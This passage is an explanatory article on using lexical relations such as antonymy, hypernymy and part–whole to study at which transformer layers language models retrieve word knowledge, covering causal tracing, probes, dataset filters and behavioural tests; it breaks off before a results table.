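# Lexical relations as tests of where language models retrieve knowledge

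## Word relations, transformer layers and what "where" means

A lexical relation is a relation between the meanings of words. For example, *hot* and *cold* are opposites, a *dog* is a kind of *animal*, and a *wheel* is part of a *car*. Researchers use these relations to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt like "The opposite of hot is" works well because it is short, most people agree on the answer, and the answer does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, one after another. Researchers can record each layer's output to see how deep in the stack the word *cold* appears, and whether *animal* appears at the same depth for *dog*.

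### Six relations and their logic

Antonymy is oppositeness (*hot*, *cold*) and synonymy is sameness of meaning (*big*, *large*). Hypernymy and hyponymy name the same relation in opposite directions. *Animal* is a hypernym of *dog*, and *dog* is a hyponym of *animal*. For parts and wholes, *wheel* is a meronym of *car*, and *car* is a holonym of *wheel*.

These relations differ in their logical properties. A relation is symmetric if, whenever it links A to B, it also links B to A, and asymmetric if it never holds in both directions. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C.

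| Relation | Example | Direction | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | *hot*, *cold* | symmetric | no |
| Synonymy | *big*, *large* | symmetric | only for exact sameness of meaning |
| Hypernymy / hyponymy | *animal*, *dog* | asymmetric, each the reverse of the other | yes |
| Holonymy / meronymy | *car*, *wheel* | asymmetric, each the reverse of the other | not reliably |

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) study all six relations. They treat hypernymy as transitive (a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal) and the part–whole relations as not transitive. The part–whole classification is not obvious, because physical parts are often transitive. A finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of a body, so a finger is part of a body. But a handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, yet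 it sounds wrong to call the handle a part of the house. Antonymy cannot be transitive, because *hot* is the opposite of *cold* and *cold* of *hot*, which would make *hot* its own opposite. Synonymy is not transitive because words have several senses. *Hard* can mean *difficult* or *solid*, but *difficult* and *solid* are not synonyms.

An experimenter can reverse an antonym prompt and still test the same relation, but reversing a hypernym prompt gives a different relation with a very different number of right answers. "A dog is a kind of" has a handful of good continuations (*animal*, *mammal*, *pet*), whereas "One kind of animal is the" has hundreds.

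### One prompt through a model

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, and most of them write text from left to right. Such a model first splits the prompt "The opposite of hot is" into tokens, the units of text it works with. It then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. If each word is one token, this gives five vectors, one for each position in the prompt.

Every layer then adds something to each vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step at position *i* and layer ℓ, leaving out some technical details, as

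*x*(*i*, ℓ) = *x*(*i*, ℓ−1) + *a*(*i*, ℓ) + *m*(*i*, ℓ)

where *x* is the running vector, *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention part and *m* that of its feed-forward part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The running vector is called the residual stream, and the habit of describing transformers in terms of it owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The plus signs are the important part. A layer adds to the stream and does not overwrite it, so whatever an early layer contributes stays there unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

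Information moves between positions only through attention, which each layer carries out with several attention heads. At the position of *is*, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including its own, mixes transformed copies of the vectors at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. A head that puts most of its weight on *hot* therefore brings information about *hot* to the end of the prompt. Information moves only forwards, so the vector at *hot* can contain information from *opposite*, which comes earlier, but not from *is*. If the prompt were "Hot is the opposite of", the vector at *hot* could not contain any information about the relation, and the model would have to combine word and relation at a later position.

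The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret this as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second adds the content that training has attached to those patterns.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at *is* into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, a 2019 model). If the model answers correctly, *cold* has the highest probability.

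It is hard to tell what happens in between. A natural guess is that the model forms representations of *hot* and of oppositeness and combines them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some support to that guess for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and the word *small*. Anthropic's researchers identified "features", internal patterns of activity that they could match to concepts, and found that features for smallness and oppositeness trigger one for largeness. They also warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

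A description of where a model retrieves knowledge must include the layer and the token position, and often the component (attention or MLP). To compare models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, which is the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer.

### The early account of factual recall

The idea that recall happens at particular layers comes mostly from work on facts about named things. The landmark paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), introduced a method called causal tracing. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is *Seattle*. The clean run processes the prompt normally and stores every internal vector. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for *Space Needle* before the first layer, which usually spoils the answer.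 The restored run keeps the noise but puts back one stored clean vector, at one layer and one position, and measures how much of the probability of *Seattle* returns.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, which was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was the effect at the subject, about a third of the way up. Most of it came from MLPs, since restoring their outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its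 last token, that the recalled information accumulates across these MLPs, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pair of sites in four models, including some that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The paper explains that restoring a single MLP or attention layer has little effect, so researchers restore a run of neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did. This is reasonable, but it tends to produce smooth, contiguous bands in the results even if the layers that matter are scattered within them.

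Geva and colleagues studied how the information travels in GPT-2 and the 28-layer model GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual queries for each. They describe three stages.

In the first step, subject enrichment, early MLPs add information the model associates with the subject to the vector at the last subject token. To measure this, the researchers converted the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and calculated what share of the top 50, excluding common words, occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For *Iron Man*, the ranking included *Marvel*, *Avenger* and *Stark*. The share came close to 50% in the later layers. It fell by about 88% when they switched off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

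Relation propagation is the movement of information from the relation words to the final position. In experiments, blocking attention from the final position to the non-subject words, several layers at a time, cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, and at higher layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the final position before information about the subject.

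Attribute extraction is the last stage. Once the relation is in place, attention at the final position extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's contribution at the final position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The extraction is more than copying, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector.

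Applied to the antonym prompt, the account would have early MLPs add associations to the representation of *hot* (*temperature*, *sun*, perhaps *cold*), the final position take in "opposite", and an attention head then extract *cold*. This doesn't settle whether "retrieval" refers to the enrichment in the early MLPs or the extraction by attention in much later layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) object that the term lacks a clear definition. They also dispute how compact the stages are, finding that the layers a fact needs are often not adjacent and that other layers can replace them. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirm the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models but find that early attention matters more in models built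 on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Retrieval zones, and three claims about a layer

A *retrieval zone* is a band of consecutive layers in which, on a stated measure, most of an answer becomes available. *Retrieval-zone dominance* is the claim that most retrieval happens in a single such band for all or nearly all relations. Both are working labels, not established terms, and few researchers with relevant results framed their tests this way.

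Dominance is a much stronger idea than a retrieval zone. If antonyms became available between layers 10 and 14 of a model and part–whole pairs between layers 20 and 25, each relation would have a retrieval zone, but there would be no dominance. Both ideas also depend on the measure, because "the answer is at layer 15" can mean any of three things.

Saying that a model retrieves an answer at layer 15 can mean that the answer is *readable* there. Someone has recovered it from that layer's vectors, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. Readability is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest. The residual stream carries information forward, so an answer that an early layer adds may stay readable for the next thirty layers, even though those layers did nothing to retrieve it. The model may also never use it. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language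 Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduces the attribute lens, which reads a chosen relation from the vectors at each layer and can reveal knowledge that never reaches the model's output. A probe's score also partly reflects what the probe itself learned in training. Cao and colleagues therefore train a second set of probes on random vectors and subtract their score, so the remainder reflects the model more than the probe.

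Saying that retrieval happens at layer 15 can mean that layer 15 *computes* the answer, adding it to a stream that did not contain it before. Causal tracing alone does not show this. The vector that Meng and colleagues restored at layer 15 contains the sum of everything the lower layers had added, so its effect shows that the information is present by then, but not which layers supplied it. To address this, they ran a further test in which they froze the MLPs at the subject in their corrupted state while restoring clean vectors. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers barely changed, which suggests that the MLPs in between do the computation. Freezing attention produced no such pattern.

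"Where" can also mean the layer whose output the model *uses* for its answer, such as layer 15. To show this, a researcher has to change something and see how it affects the final prediction, as Geva and colleagues did when they blocked attention. They say that their method finds where critical information propagates, not where it is located.

A word can be readable at a position without being computed there or used later. When an attention head copies *cold* from one position to another, the model uses the head, but the head has computed nothing new. An MLP may compute *cold* at a position that no later head draws on. Showing that the antonym is readable at a position is therefore not enough to establish that the model "retrieves" it there. That also requires evidence that the model computes the antonym at that position and uses the result.

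### Recognition and completion

Experiments on lexical relations come in two designs. A *recognition design* supplies both words, and the task is to identify the relation between them. The simplest version is a question such as "Is cold the opposite of hot?" In a more elaborate version by Cao and colleagues, a probe receives a model's vectors for two words and chooses among the six relations and "unrelated". A *completion design* supplies one word and a relation, and the model has to produce the other word. Examples include "The opposite of hot is" and the prompts in the work on factual recall.

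Only completion tests retrieval directly. In a recognition experiment, *cold* is already given, and the task is to judge the pair. A model can often do that from loose cues, such as both words concerning temperature, and with seven options even a random guess is sometimes right. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the two vectors come from different sentences, so the model never processes the words together, and only the probe compares them. The result can show whether the vectors hold enough information to tell the relations apart, but not whether, or at which layer, the model retrieves *cold* when given *hot*.

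In a completion task, the relation words alone narrow the range of likely answers. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention heads that attend to the relation and make many answers of the right type more probable, largely regardless of the subject. This helps to explain why wrong answers of the right type rank high in a model's output. If *cold* becomes more probable at some layer, *dark*, *small* and every other word that often ends such a sentence may be rising with it. A careful experiment therefore compares the probability of *cold* with that of other plausible opposites.

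### Is "cold is the opposite of hot" a fact?

Lexical relations have the same form as factual ones. "Paris is the capital of France" and "cold is the opposite of hot" both consist of a subject, a relation and an object. Hernandez and colleagues put both kinds in one dataset of 47 relations, including 26 factual and 6 linguistic ones. A model learns both kinds from text, and experimenters can test both by giving it a sentence with the last word missing.

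The two sentences differ in what makes them true. If France moved its capital to Lyon, the sentence about Paris would become false even though its words kept their meanings. The sentence about *hot* and *cold* can become false only if English changes. Cao and colleagues rely on roughly this distinction when they leave named entities out of their word pairs because interpreting such names takes encyclopaedic knowledge. The distinction is not sharp, though. That a whale is a mammal is partly a matter of what *whale* means and partly a discovery of zoology, and that cars have wheels is plainly a fact about the world. Hypernyms and meronyms like these draw more on ordinary knowledge of the world than antonyms and synonyms, which are closest to pure word meaning.

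A name such as *Space Needle* usually spans several tokens, while a common word such as *hot* is normally one. According to the earlier research Hochman and colleagues describe, early attention layers first have to gather information from a name's tokens at the last token. A single-token word requires less of this, so a model could be able to look up an antonym at a layer where it is still combining a name's tokens. A depth measured on landmarks and footballers may therefore not hold for opposites.

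## Which relations are tested and how the word pairs are chosen

Any claim about where a model retrieves antonyms depends on which antonyms are tested, and researchers take most of their lists from a few sources. If the antonyms are common adjectives and the part–whole pairs are rare nouns, the model may appear to retrieve the two relations in different layers only because the words differ in frequency and part of speech.

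### Where the pairs come from

The largest source is WordNet, an English lexical database that sorts words into *synsets*, which are sets of synonyms for one concept. *Dog* the animal and *dog* the insult therefore belong to different synsets. WordNet links synsets by relation, and a short program can collect thousands of word pairs from it.

The number of pairs depends on how they are sampled. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 pairs at random for each of four relations. Cao and colleagues (2026) used only nouns from SemCor, a collection of 352 articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb. This gave them 3,571 hypernym pairs but only 354 meronym pairs and 137 antonym pairs.

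Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. Its lexicographic part, which covers word meanings, has ten sets of 50 source words, and a source word can have several accepted answers. Gromann, Gonçalo Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *MultiLexBATS*, produced versions of this part in 15 languages and found errors in the original. It listed *bird* as a part of *bird* and *fox* as a kind of domestic animal, and it paired *bed* with *twin*, apparently a fragment of *twin bed*. They attribute the broken compounds to BATS having been built largely automatically.

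The other two inventories come from studies of how models work internally. The dataset by Hernandez and colleagues has six linguistic relations. Five concern spelling or grammar, such as a word's first letter or a verb's past tense, and only the sixth, adjective antonyms, is lexical. The dataset also includes hypernymy, but classes it as a commonsense relation called "object superclass". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 40 simple tasks for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, including translation and naming capital cities. Two of the tasks are lexical relations, with pairs from a dataset that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2017.

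| Source | Lexical relations | Number of pairs | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, sampled by Cao and colleagues (2026) | all six | hypernymy 3,571; hyponymy 3,573; synonymy 1,637; meronymy 354; holonymy 353; antonymy 137 | verbs and adjectives |
| WordNet, sampled by Diera and Scherp | synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy, hyponymy | 1,000 each | part–whole |
| BATS, lexicographic part | hypernymy (2 sets), hyponymy (1), meronymy (3), synonymy (2), antonymy (2) | 50 source words per set, with varying numbers of answers | holonymy as a set of its own |
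| Hernandez and colleagues | antonymy, hypernymy | 100 and 76 | synonymy, hyponymy, part–whole |
| Todd and colleagues | antonymy, synonymy | 2,398 and 2,881 | hypernymy, hyponymy, part–whole |

Three of the five inventories leave out part–whole relations. So did a 2020 competition described by Gromann and colleagues, in which teams classified word pairs in four languages as synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms or unrelated. The data descriptions for the three inventories include no reason for the omission. Diera and Scherp do explain why they chose their four relations. They say synonymy and antonymy show whether a model can tell similarity from opposition, and the hierarchical relations show whether it has structured concepts or only surface associations. Their reason for including hierarchical relations would also justify including part–whole relations.

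The most likely reasons are practical. The SemCor sample has ten hypernym pairs for every meronym pair. "Part of" also covers several relations, which is why BATS has separate sets for substances, members and parts. Meronymy can also be hard to distinguish from hypernymy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) cite an example from the linguistic literature, where a table is a kind of furniture but can also be called part of the furniture. Their sources contained no holonym pairs, so they made some by reversing 234 meronym pairs.

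### Why antonymy, hypernymy and part–whole

Despite these gaps, researchers who want to cover lexical relations with a few cases usually choose antonymy, hypernymy and part–whole. Ready-made lexicons contain all three, and each has a different combination of symmetry and transitivity. Finding that one band of layers handles three such different relations would be stronger evidence for retrieval-zone dominance than finding that it handles three similar ones. The answers are also short, usually a single common word, so a researcher can track one probability through the layers without judging a whole sentence.

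Researchers have given the three relations very unequal attention. Cao and colleagues (2026) describe hypernymy as the only well-studied relation. Much of the evidence about the others comes from small sets, or from experiments in which antonymy was one task among dozens.

### Canonical opposites

Some pairs of opposites are more firmly established than others, and linguists call the established pairs canonical. In WordNet, *large* and *big* share a synset, but *large* has *small* as its antonym and *big* has *little*. Few English speakers would call *large* and *little* opposites, even though their meanings are opposed.

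Canonical antonym pairs tend to occur together. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence. In 1989 Charles and Miller proposed that opposites occur in the same sentence more often than chance would predict. Justeson and Katz supported this in 1991 with 35 prototypical adjective pairs from an older list and another 22 frequent ones. They also found that opposites tend to fill matching slots in parallel constructions (as in "hot days and cold nights"). Fellbaum ran similar experiments in 1995 on 47 pairs that included nouns, verbs and adverbs. Cao and colleagues (2024) cite 2007 corpus work by Jones and colleagues, and later experiments on people, as confirmation that some antonym pairs are better examples of the relation than others.

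A language model can complete an antonym prompt correctly without any notion of oppositeness. Models learn by predicting words from their surroundings, so one trained on thousands of instances of "hot and cold" may promote *cold* after *hot* whatever the prompt asks for. This association might already be present in the vector at *hot* in an early layer, before the word "opposite" has had any influence. A researcher would then mistake the layer where word association appears for the layer where the model retrieves antonyms. A simple control is to put the same word in a different prompt, such as "Another word for hot is". If *cold* also rises at the same layer there, the rise is little evidence of antonymy.

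Mohammad and colleagues note that other related words, not just antonyms, also occur together more often than chance. In their corpus test, strongly contrasting pairs did so significantly more than near-synonyms, but the two groups overlapped too much for co-occurrence to separate them. The problem is therefore one of degree, and it is probably worst for the short lists of textbook opposites that experimenters like to use. Drawing antonyms from WordNet does not obviously help, because its coverage is limited. When Mohammad and colleagues looked at vocabulary questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, more than 90% of the contrasting pairs were not listed as antonyms in WordNet.

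### Five filters

**Single tokens.** Many completion experiments use only words that the model handles as one token, because the answer then depends on a single prediction. Todd and colleagues required this of both words in their antonym and synonym pairs. Cao and colleagues (2024) compared six models and kept only nouns that were in the vocabulary of all six. This rule excludes long and rare words, as well as many compounds, which are more common among parts (*armrest*, *mudguard*) than among opposites. It may also make retrieval look earlier than it is for the vocabulary as a whole, since the model doesn't have to assemble single-token words from several pieces.

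The alternatives also have problems. Cao and colleagues (2026) average the vectors of a word's pieces, which mixes positions that may carry different information. Hernandez and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. In a model that splits *unhappy* after *un*, any word starting with the token *un* would count as the opposite of *happy*.

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested hypernymy in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks. According to Cao and colleagues (2024), it excluded every target word with more than one sense, which left 576. This avoids disputes about which answer is right, but common words tend to have the most senses, so the remaining words are unrepresentative. The filter could also bias results about which layers retrieve the hypernym. A model has to use context to work out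 which sense of *bank* is meant, and if that takes several layers, it will reach the hypernyms of one-sense words in earlier layers.

Hanna and Mareček (2021) instead fixed the sense with an example sentence, and BERT's accuracy unexpectedly fell by about 0.05. Cao and colleagues (2024) accepted answers for any sense of the target word and dropped words that stand in two relations to it. *Conclusion*, for example, is both a synonym and a hyponym of *ending* in WordNet, depending on the sense. Accepting every sense also produces odd pairs. BATS lists *gun* as a part of *car*, probably because WordNet has *gun* as another word for the accelerator pedal. The pair puzzled the translators who worked on BATS.

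**Part of speech.** In the set by Hernandez and colleagues, the antonyms are adjectives and the superclass items are nouns. If antonyms peaked at a different layer from hypernyms, this difference in part of speech could be the cause. Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using only nouns because, they say, no other part of speech supports all six relations. This excludes *hot* and *cold*, along with most of the opposites people would think of first. Diera and Scherp instead matched the overall proportions in WordNet: 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. These proportions can't hold within every relation, because adjectives have no hypernyms in WordNet.

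Cao and colleagues (2024) counted the correct answers for each target word, including those from all its WordNet senses and some indirect links. The average was 1.1 for antonymy, 2.5 for holonymy, 2.9 for meronymy, 3.0 for synonymy, 8.9 for hypernymy and 20.5 for hyponymy. Many experiments nevertheless accept only one answer. Todd and colleagues found both *difficult* and *complex* listed as opposites of *simple*. In such cases, they had GPT-4 propose an answer and checked it by hand. Some earlier work entered *orange* twice, once with *fruit* and once with *color* as the correct answer, but looked only at the model's top prediction, so a model that knew both could score at most 0.5 on *orange*.

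Accepting only one answer can distort a layer profile, and so can accepting many. Suppose a model's middle layers favour *animal* for *dog* and its late layers favour *pet*. If *animal* is the only accepted answer, it will look as if the model retrieved the hypernym and then lost it. If twenty words count as correct, one of them is more likely to rank high by luck, and retrieval will seem to start too early. The second error would affect hyponymy far more than antonymy.

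The article before the blank can also narrow the answers. BERT's suggestions for "a hammer is a" included *tool* and *weapon*, while its suggestions for "a hammer is an" included *object* and *instrument*. Ravichander and colleagues chose the article that suited the expected answer, so their prompt for *moth* ended in "an" because the expected answer was *insect*. Cao and colleagues (2024) object that this makes it impossible to tell whether a model knows the word's meaning or is using the article as a clue. They ran prompts with both articles and merged the results.

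Testing only the word pairs a model already gets right makes sense, because there is no point in looking for the layer at which a model retrieves an answer it cannot give. But it also means that different models are tested on different words. Out of 100 antonym pairs, Hernandez and colleagues kept an average of 57.5 for GPT-2 XL, 64 for GPT-J and 68.5 for the larger LLaMA-13B, so a difference between these models in the depth of retrieval could partly reflect the words. For hypernyms, GPT-J kept about 53 of 76 pairs. (Each prompt used eight pairs as worked examples, so probably only 92 antonym pairs and 68 hypernym pairs were tested.) The remaining pairs are the ones that are easy for the model, which for antonyms may well be the canonical pairs.

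Todd and colleagues checked how much the filter matters for their own method, in which they insert a vector at one layer and measure whether the model then performs the task. With GPT-J, the layer-by-layer results were nearly the same with and without the filter, apart from small drops on a few tasks. This is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of intervention, and their tasks don't include part–whole pairs.

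### Lexical leakage

Recognition designs have a further problem. The researcher usually trains a probe on some word pairs and tests it on others, and if the same words occur in both sets, the probe can learn about the words instead of the relation. In the simplest case, a probe has seen *animal* as the correct hypernym so often that it classifies every pair containing *animal* as correct. Researchers call this lexical memorisation, and they call the overlap that allows it lexical leakage.

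To measure how large the effect can be, Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, to predict from BERT's vectors for two words whether one was a hypernym of the other. Cao and colleagues (2026) report that the probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when the hypernym was new but the other word had appeared in training. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 0.60, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The probe had apparently learned facts about particular words, perhaps which region of BERT's vector space contained the hypernyms of *robin*, and very little about hypernymy in general.

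Leakage can distort comparisons between layers as well as inflate scores. A probe that works by recognising words will do well wherever word identity is easy to decode, including in the earliest layers. Its accuracy could therefore be flat across layers, or peak early, for a relation that the model represents much later.

The remedy is a word-disjoint split, in which no word appears in both training and test pairs. Cao and colleagues (2026) divide the dictionary forms of the words into two groups and keep a pair only if both words fall in the same group. If the pair *body* and *leg* is in the training set, no test pair may contain *body*, *bodies*, *leg* or *legs*. They also take the two words from different sentences, so the probe cannot rely on a shared context. Diera and Scherp also use a word-disjoint split.

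Such splits leave few pairs for testing. If a researcher puts a random fifth of the words in the test group, a given pair has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of having both words in that group and a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of having both in training. The other 32% of pairs have one word in each group and have to be dropped. With 137 antonym pairs, that leaves five or six to test on. Cao and colleagues address this by rotating the test group through all the words and repeating the procedure. A split of this kind also leaves similar words on both sides, so a probe tested on a new word, such as *kitten*, may have been trained on a very similar one, such as *cat*.

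Completion experiments don't train a probe of this sort, but they have a milder form of the problem. If several of the worked examples in a prompt have the answer *animal*, a model can answer some items correctly by repeating it. Todd and colleagues guard against this in their search for the attention heads that matter by using only tasks on which the model does better than it would by always giving the most common answer.

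### Thirty items through the filters

An invented example shows how unevenly the filters fall. Each item gives the model the first word and expects the second:

- Antonyms: *hot–cold*, *big–small*, *fast–slow*, *happy–sad*, *light–dark*, *old–young*, *hard–soft*, *rich–poor*, *day–night*, *war–peace*.
- Hypernyms: *dog–animal*, *shirt–clothing*, *hammer–tool*, *apple–fruit*, *car–vehicle*, *beer–drink*, *orange–fruit*, *table–furniture*, *dachshund–dog*, *harpsichord–instrument*.
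- Part–whole: *wheel–car*, *finger–hand*, *leaf–tree*, *roof–house*, *trunk–tree*, *key–piano*, *nail–finger*, *steering wheel–car*, *mudguard–bicycle*, *armrest–chair*.

The token filter below assumes a vocabulary like GPT-2's, where everyday words are single tokens and words like *dachshund* are not. The sense filter is less strict than the rule Ravichander and colleagues used. It drops an item only if the first word has a second everyday meaning that would change the answer, as *light* (not heavy) and *trunk* (of an elephant) do. A strict WordNet rule would remove nearly all the antonyms.

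| Filter | Antonyms kept | Hypernyms kept | Part–whole kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are single tokens | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| No second everyday meaning | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Nouns only | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Only one correct answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First three together | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| All four | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The one-answer rule removes every hypernym item, because more than one general term fits (a dachshund is a dog and an animal), and every part–whole item, because more than one whole fits (cars and bicycles both have wheels). Researchers who want one answer per item for these relations therefore have to choose one and count the rest as wrong, which they rarely need to do for antonyms. The noun filter instead removes all the opposites except *day–night* and *war–peace*.

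Most experimenters would skip the noun filter and choose the pairs they prefer. They would then have seven antonym pairs, nearly all canonical, to compare with six hypernym pairs and four part–whole pairs. Keeping only the pairs the model gets right would shrink the sets further. At GPT-J's rates in the data from Hernandez and colleagues, about seven in ten antonym pairs and slightly more of the hypernym pairs would remain. There is no figure for part–whole pairs.

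A word-disjoint split also affects the sets differently. The ten antonym pairs share no words, so a researcher can divide them freely. Among the hypernyms, *dachshund–dog* has to stay with *dog–animal*, and the *apple* pair with the *orange* pair. Part–whole pairs that share *finger*, *tree* or *car* also have to stay together. *Car* occurs in *car–vehicle* too, so if a probe has to tell the relations apart, all three *car* pairs must be on the same side of the split.

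## Behavioural tests: do models know these relations?

Behavioural tests measure a model's knowledge of a relation by comparing its answers with a list of correct ones, without looking inside the model. In most of these tests, models do best on antonymy and badly on at least some part–whole questions, but the gap varies greatly from test to test.

### Completing the sentence

Cao and colleagues (2024) gave the same unfinished sentences to six models and to 48 people recruited online. Two sizes each of BERT and the similar RoBERTa are masked models, which fill in blanks. The other two models, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, write from left to right. The researchers combined 40 prompts with over 1,200 nouns to make items such as "a wall is a part of a". Four people answered each item with up to five nouns, and the researchers ranked the pooled answers by frequency to compare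 them with a model's ranked predictions.

They scored the answers on five measures:

- *Soundness* is the share of items on which the top answer is correct. For the *wall* prompt, *building* counts as correct and *partition* doesn't. People scored 0.90 on antonymy and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the other relations. The best model scored 0.57 on antonymy and typically around 0.30 elsewhere.
- *Completeness* is the share of the correct answers a model finds when it gets as many guesses as there are correct answers. If *orange* has the hypernyms *fruit* and *color*, and a model's first two guesses are *fruit* and *tree*, it scores 0.5. Outside antonymy, people scored 0.38 to 0.50 and every model stayed below 0.25.
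- *Symmetry* applies only to antonymy and synonymy. A model gets credit for *day* and *night* only if each word is among its top five answers for the other. People scored 0.88 on antonymy and 0.65 on synonymy, against 0.67 and 0.34 for the best model.
- *Prototypicality* measures how closely a model's answers match people's. Half the score depends on whether the model's first answer is also the most common human one (*building* for *wall*), and half on how similar the two rankings are. The best score was 0.44 on antonymy, and no model reached 0.30 on synonymy, hypernymy or holonymy. For hyponyms and meronyms, people's answers varied too much for any one of them to count as typical.
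- *Distinguishability* measures whether words in the requested relation rank above words in other relations. For *wall*, the ranking *building, house, arch, partition* is better than *building, arch, partition, house*, because *arch* and *partition* stand in different relations to *wall*. With six relations, there are 30 ways to ask for one and get another. Averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, people kept 21.3 of these apart and the models between 7.5 and 12.3.

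The models score below people on every relation, but the comparison somewhat favours people. The participants were told to answer with single nouns, while the models were given only the unfinished sentence. A left-to-right model could reasonably continue "a wall is a part of a" with *larger*, which counts as wrong. The top three continuations of "an answer is similar to" included *in* for one Llama model and *but* for the other. The answer lists also have gaps. On six of the seven prompts, people and all six models gave *university* as the whole to which a professor belongs, but it was not on the list.

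The prompt's wording also makes a large difference. Llama-3-8B's 0.57 on antonymy is an average over nine prompts, and it scored 0.86 with its best prompt, "the word X has an opposite meaning of the word Y". The following table gives each model's soundness with its best prompt for each relation.

| Relation asked for | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
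| Synonym | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Hypernym | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Hyponym | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Holonym (part to whole) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Meronym (whole to part) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates the models' scores, but all three still score highest on antonymy. Model size matters much less than one might expect. Direction matters a lot. Llama-3-8B is far better at naming the whole from the part than the part from the whole, while the much smaller RoBERTa-large does equally well both ways. Cao and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", the finding that left-to-right models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They think masked models do better because these models see the context on both sides of a word. Since most work on locating knowledge uses left-to-right models, a result for "part–whole" in general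 could hide a large difference between the two directions.

The high antonymy scores are also partly misleading. Given "an answer is similar to", five of the six models ranked *question* first, whereas people put *response* first. The masked models tended to promote antonyms whatever the relation in the prompt. Cao and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from opposites occurring together in phrases like "day or night", which also makes some pairs canonical.

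### Judging two definitions

In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) replaced the words with glosses (dictionary definitions of a single sense) to reduce the help from such word associations. They dropped any pair in which a gloss contained the word it defined. Glosses also remove an ambiguity. *Night* is the opposite of *day* in the sense of daylight, but part of a *day* of 24 hours. They tested 17 much newer models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

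In this recognition test, the model reads two glosses and chooses among hypernym, hyponym, antonym, holonym and meronym, then repeats the task with the glosses in the opposite order. It gets credit only if both answers are right. For *bird* and *animal*, the correct answers are "hypernym" in one order and "hyponym" in the other, while for opposites the correct answer is "antonym" both times. The set has 2,332 hypernym pairs, 659 holonym pairs and only 78 antonym pairs, with glosses in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. Among the models that beat random guessing overall, with and without examples, scores varied fairly little across languages.

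The table shows F1 scores for four of the stronger models when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines how many of the pairs with a given relation the model finds and how often it is right when it names that relation. The classifier is a small neural network trained on other gloss pairs from the same set.

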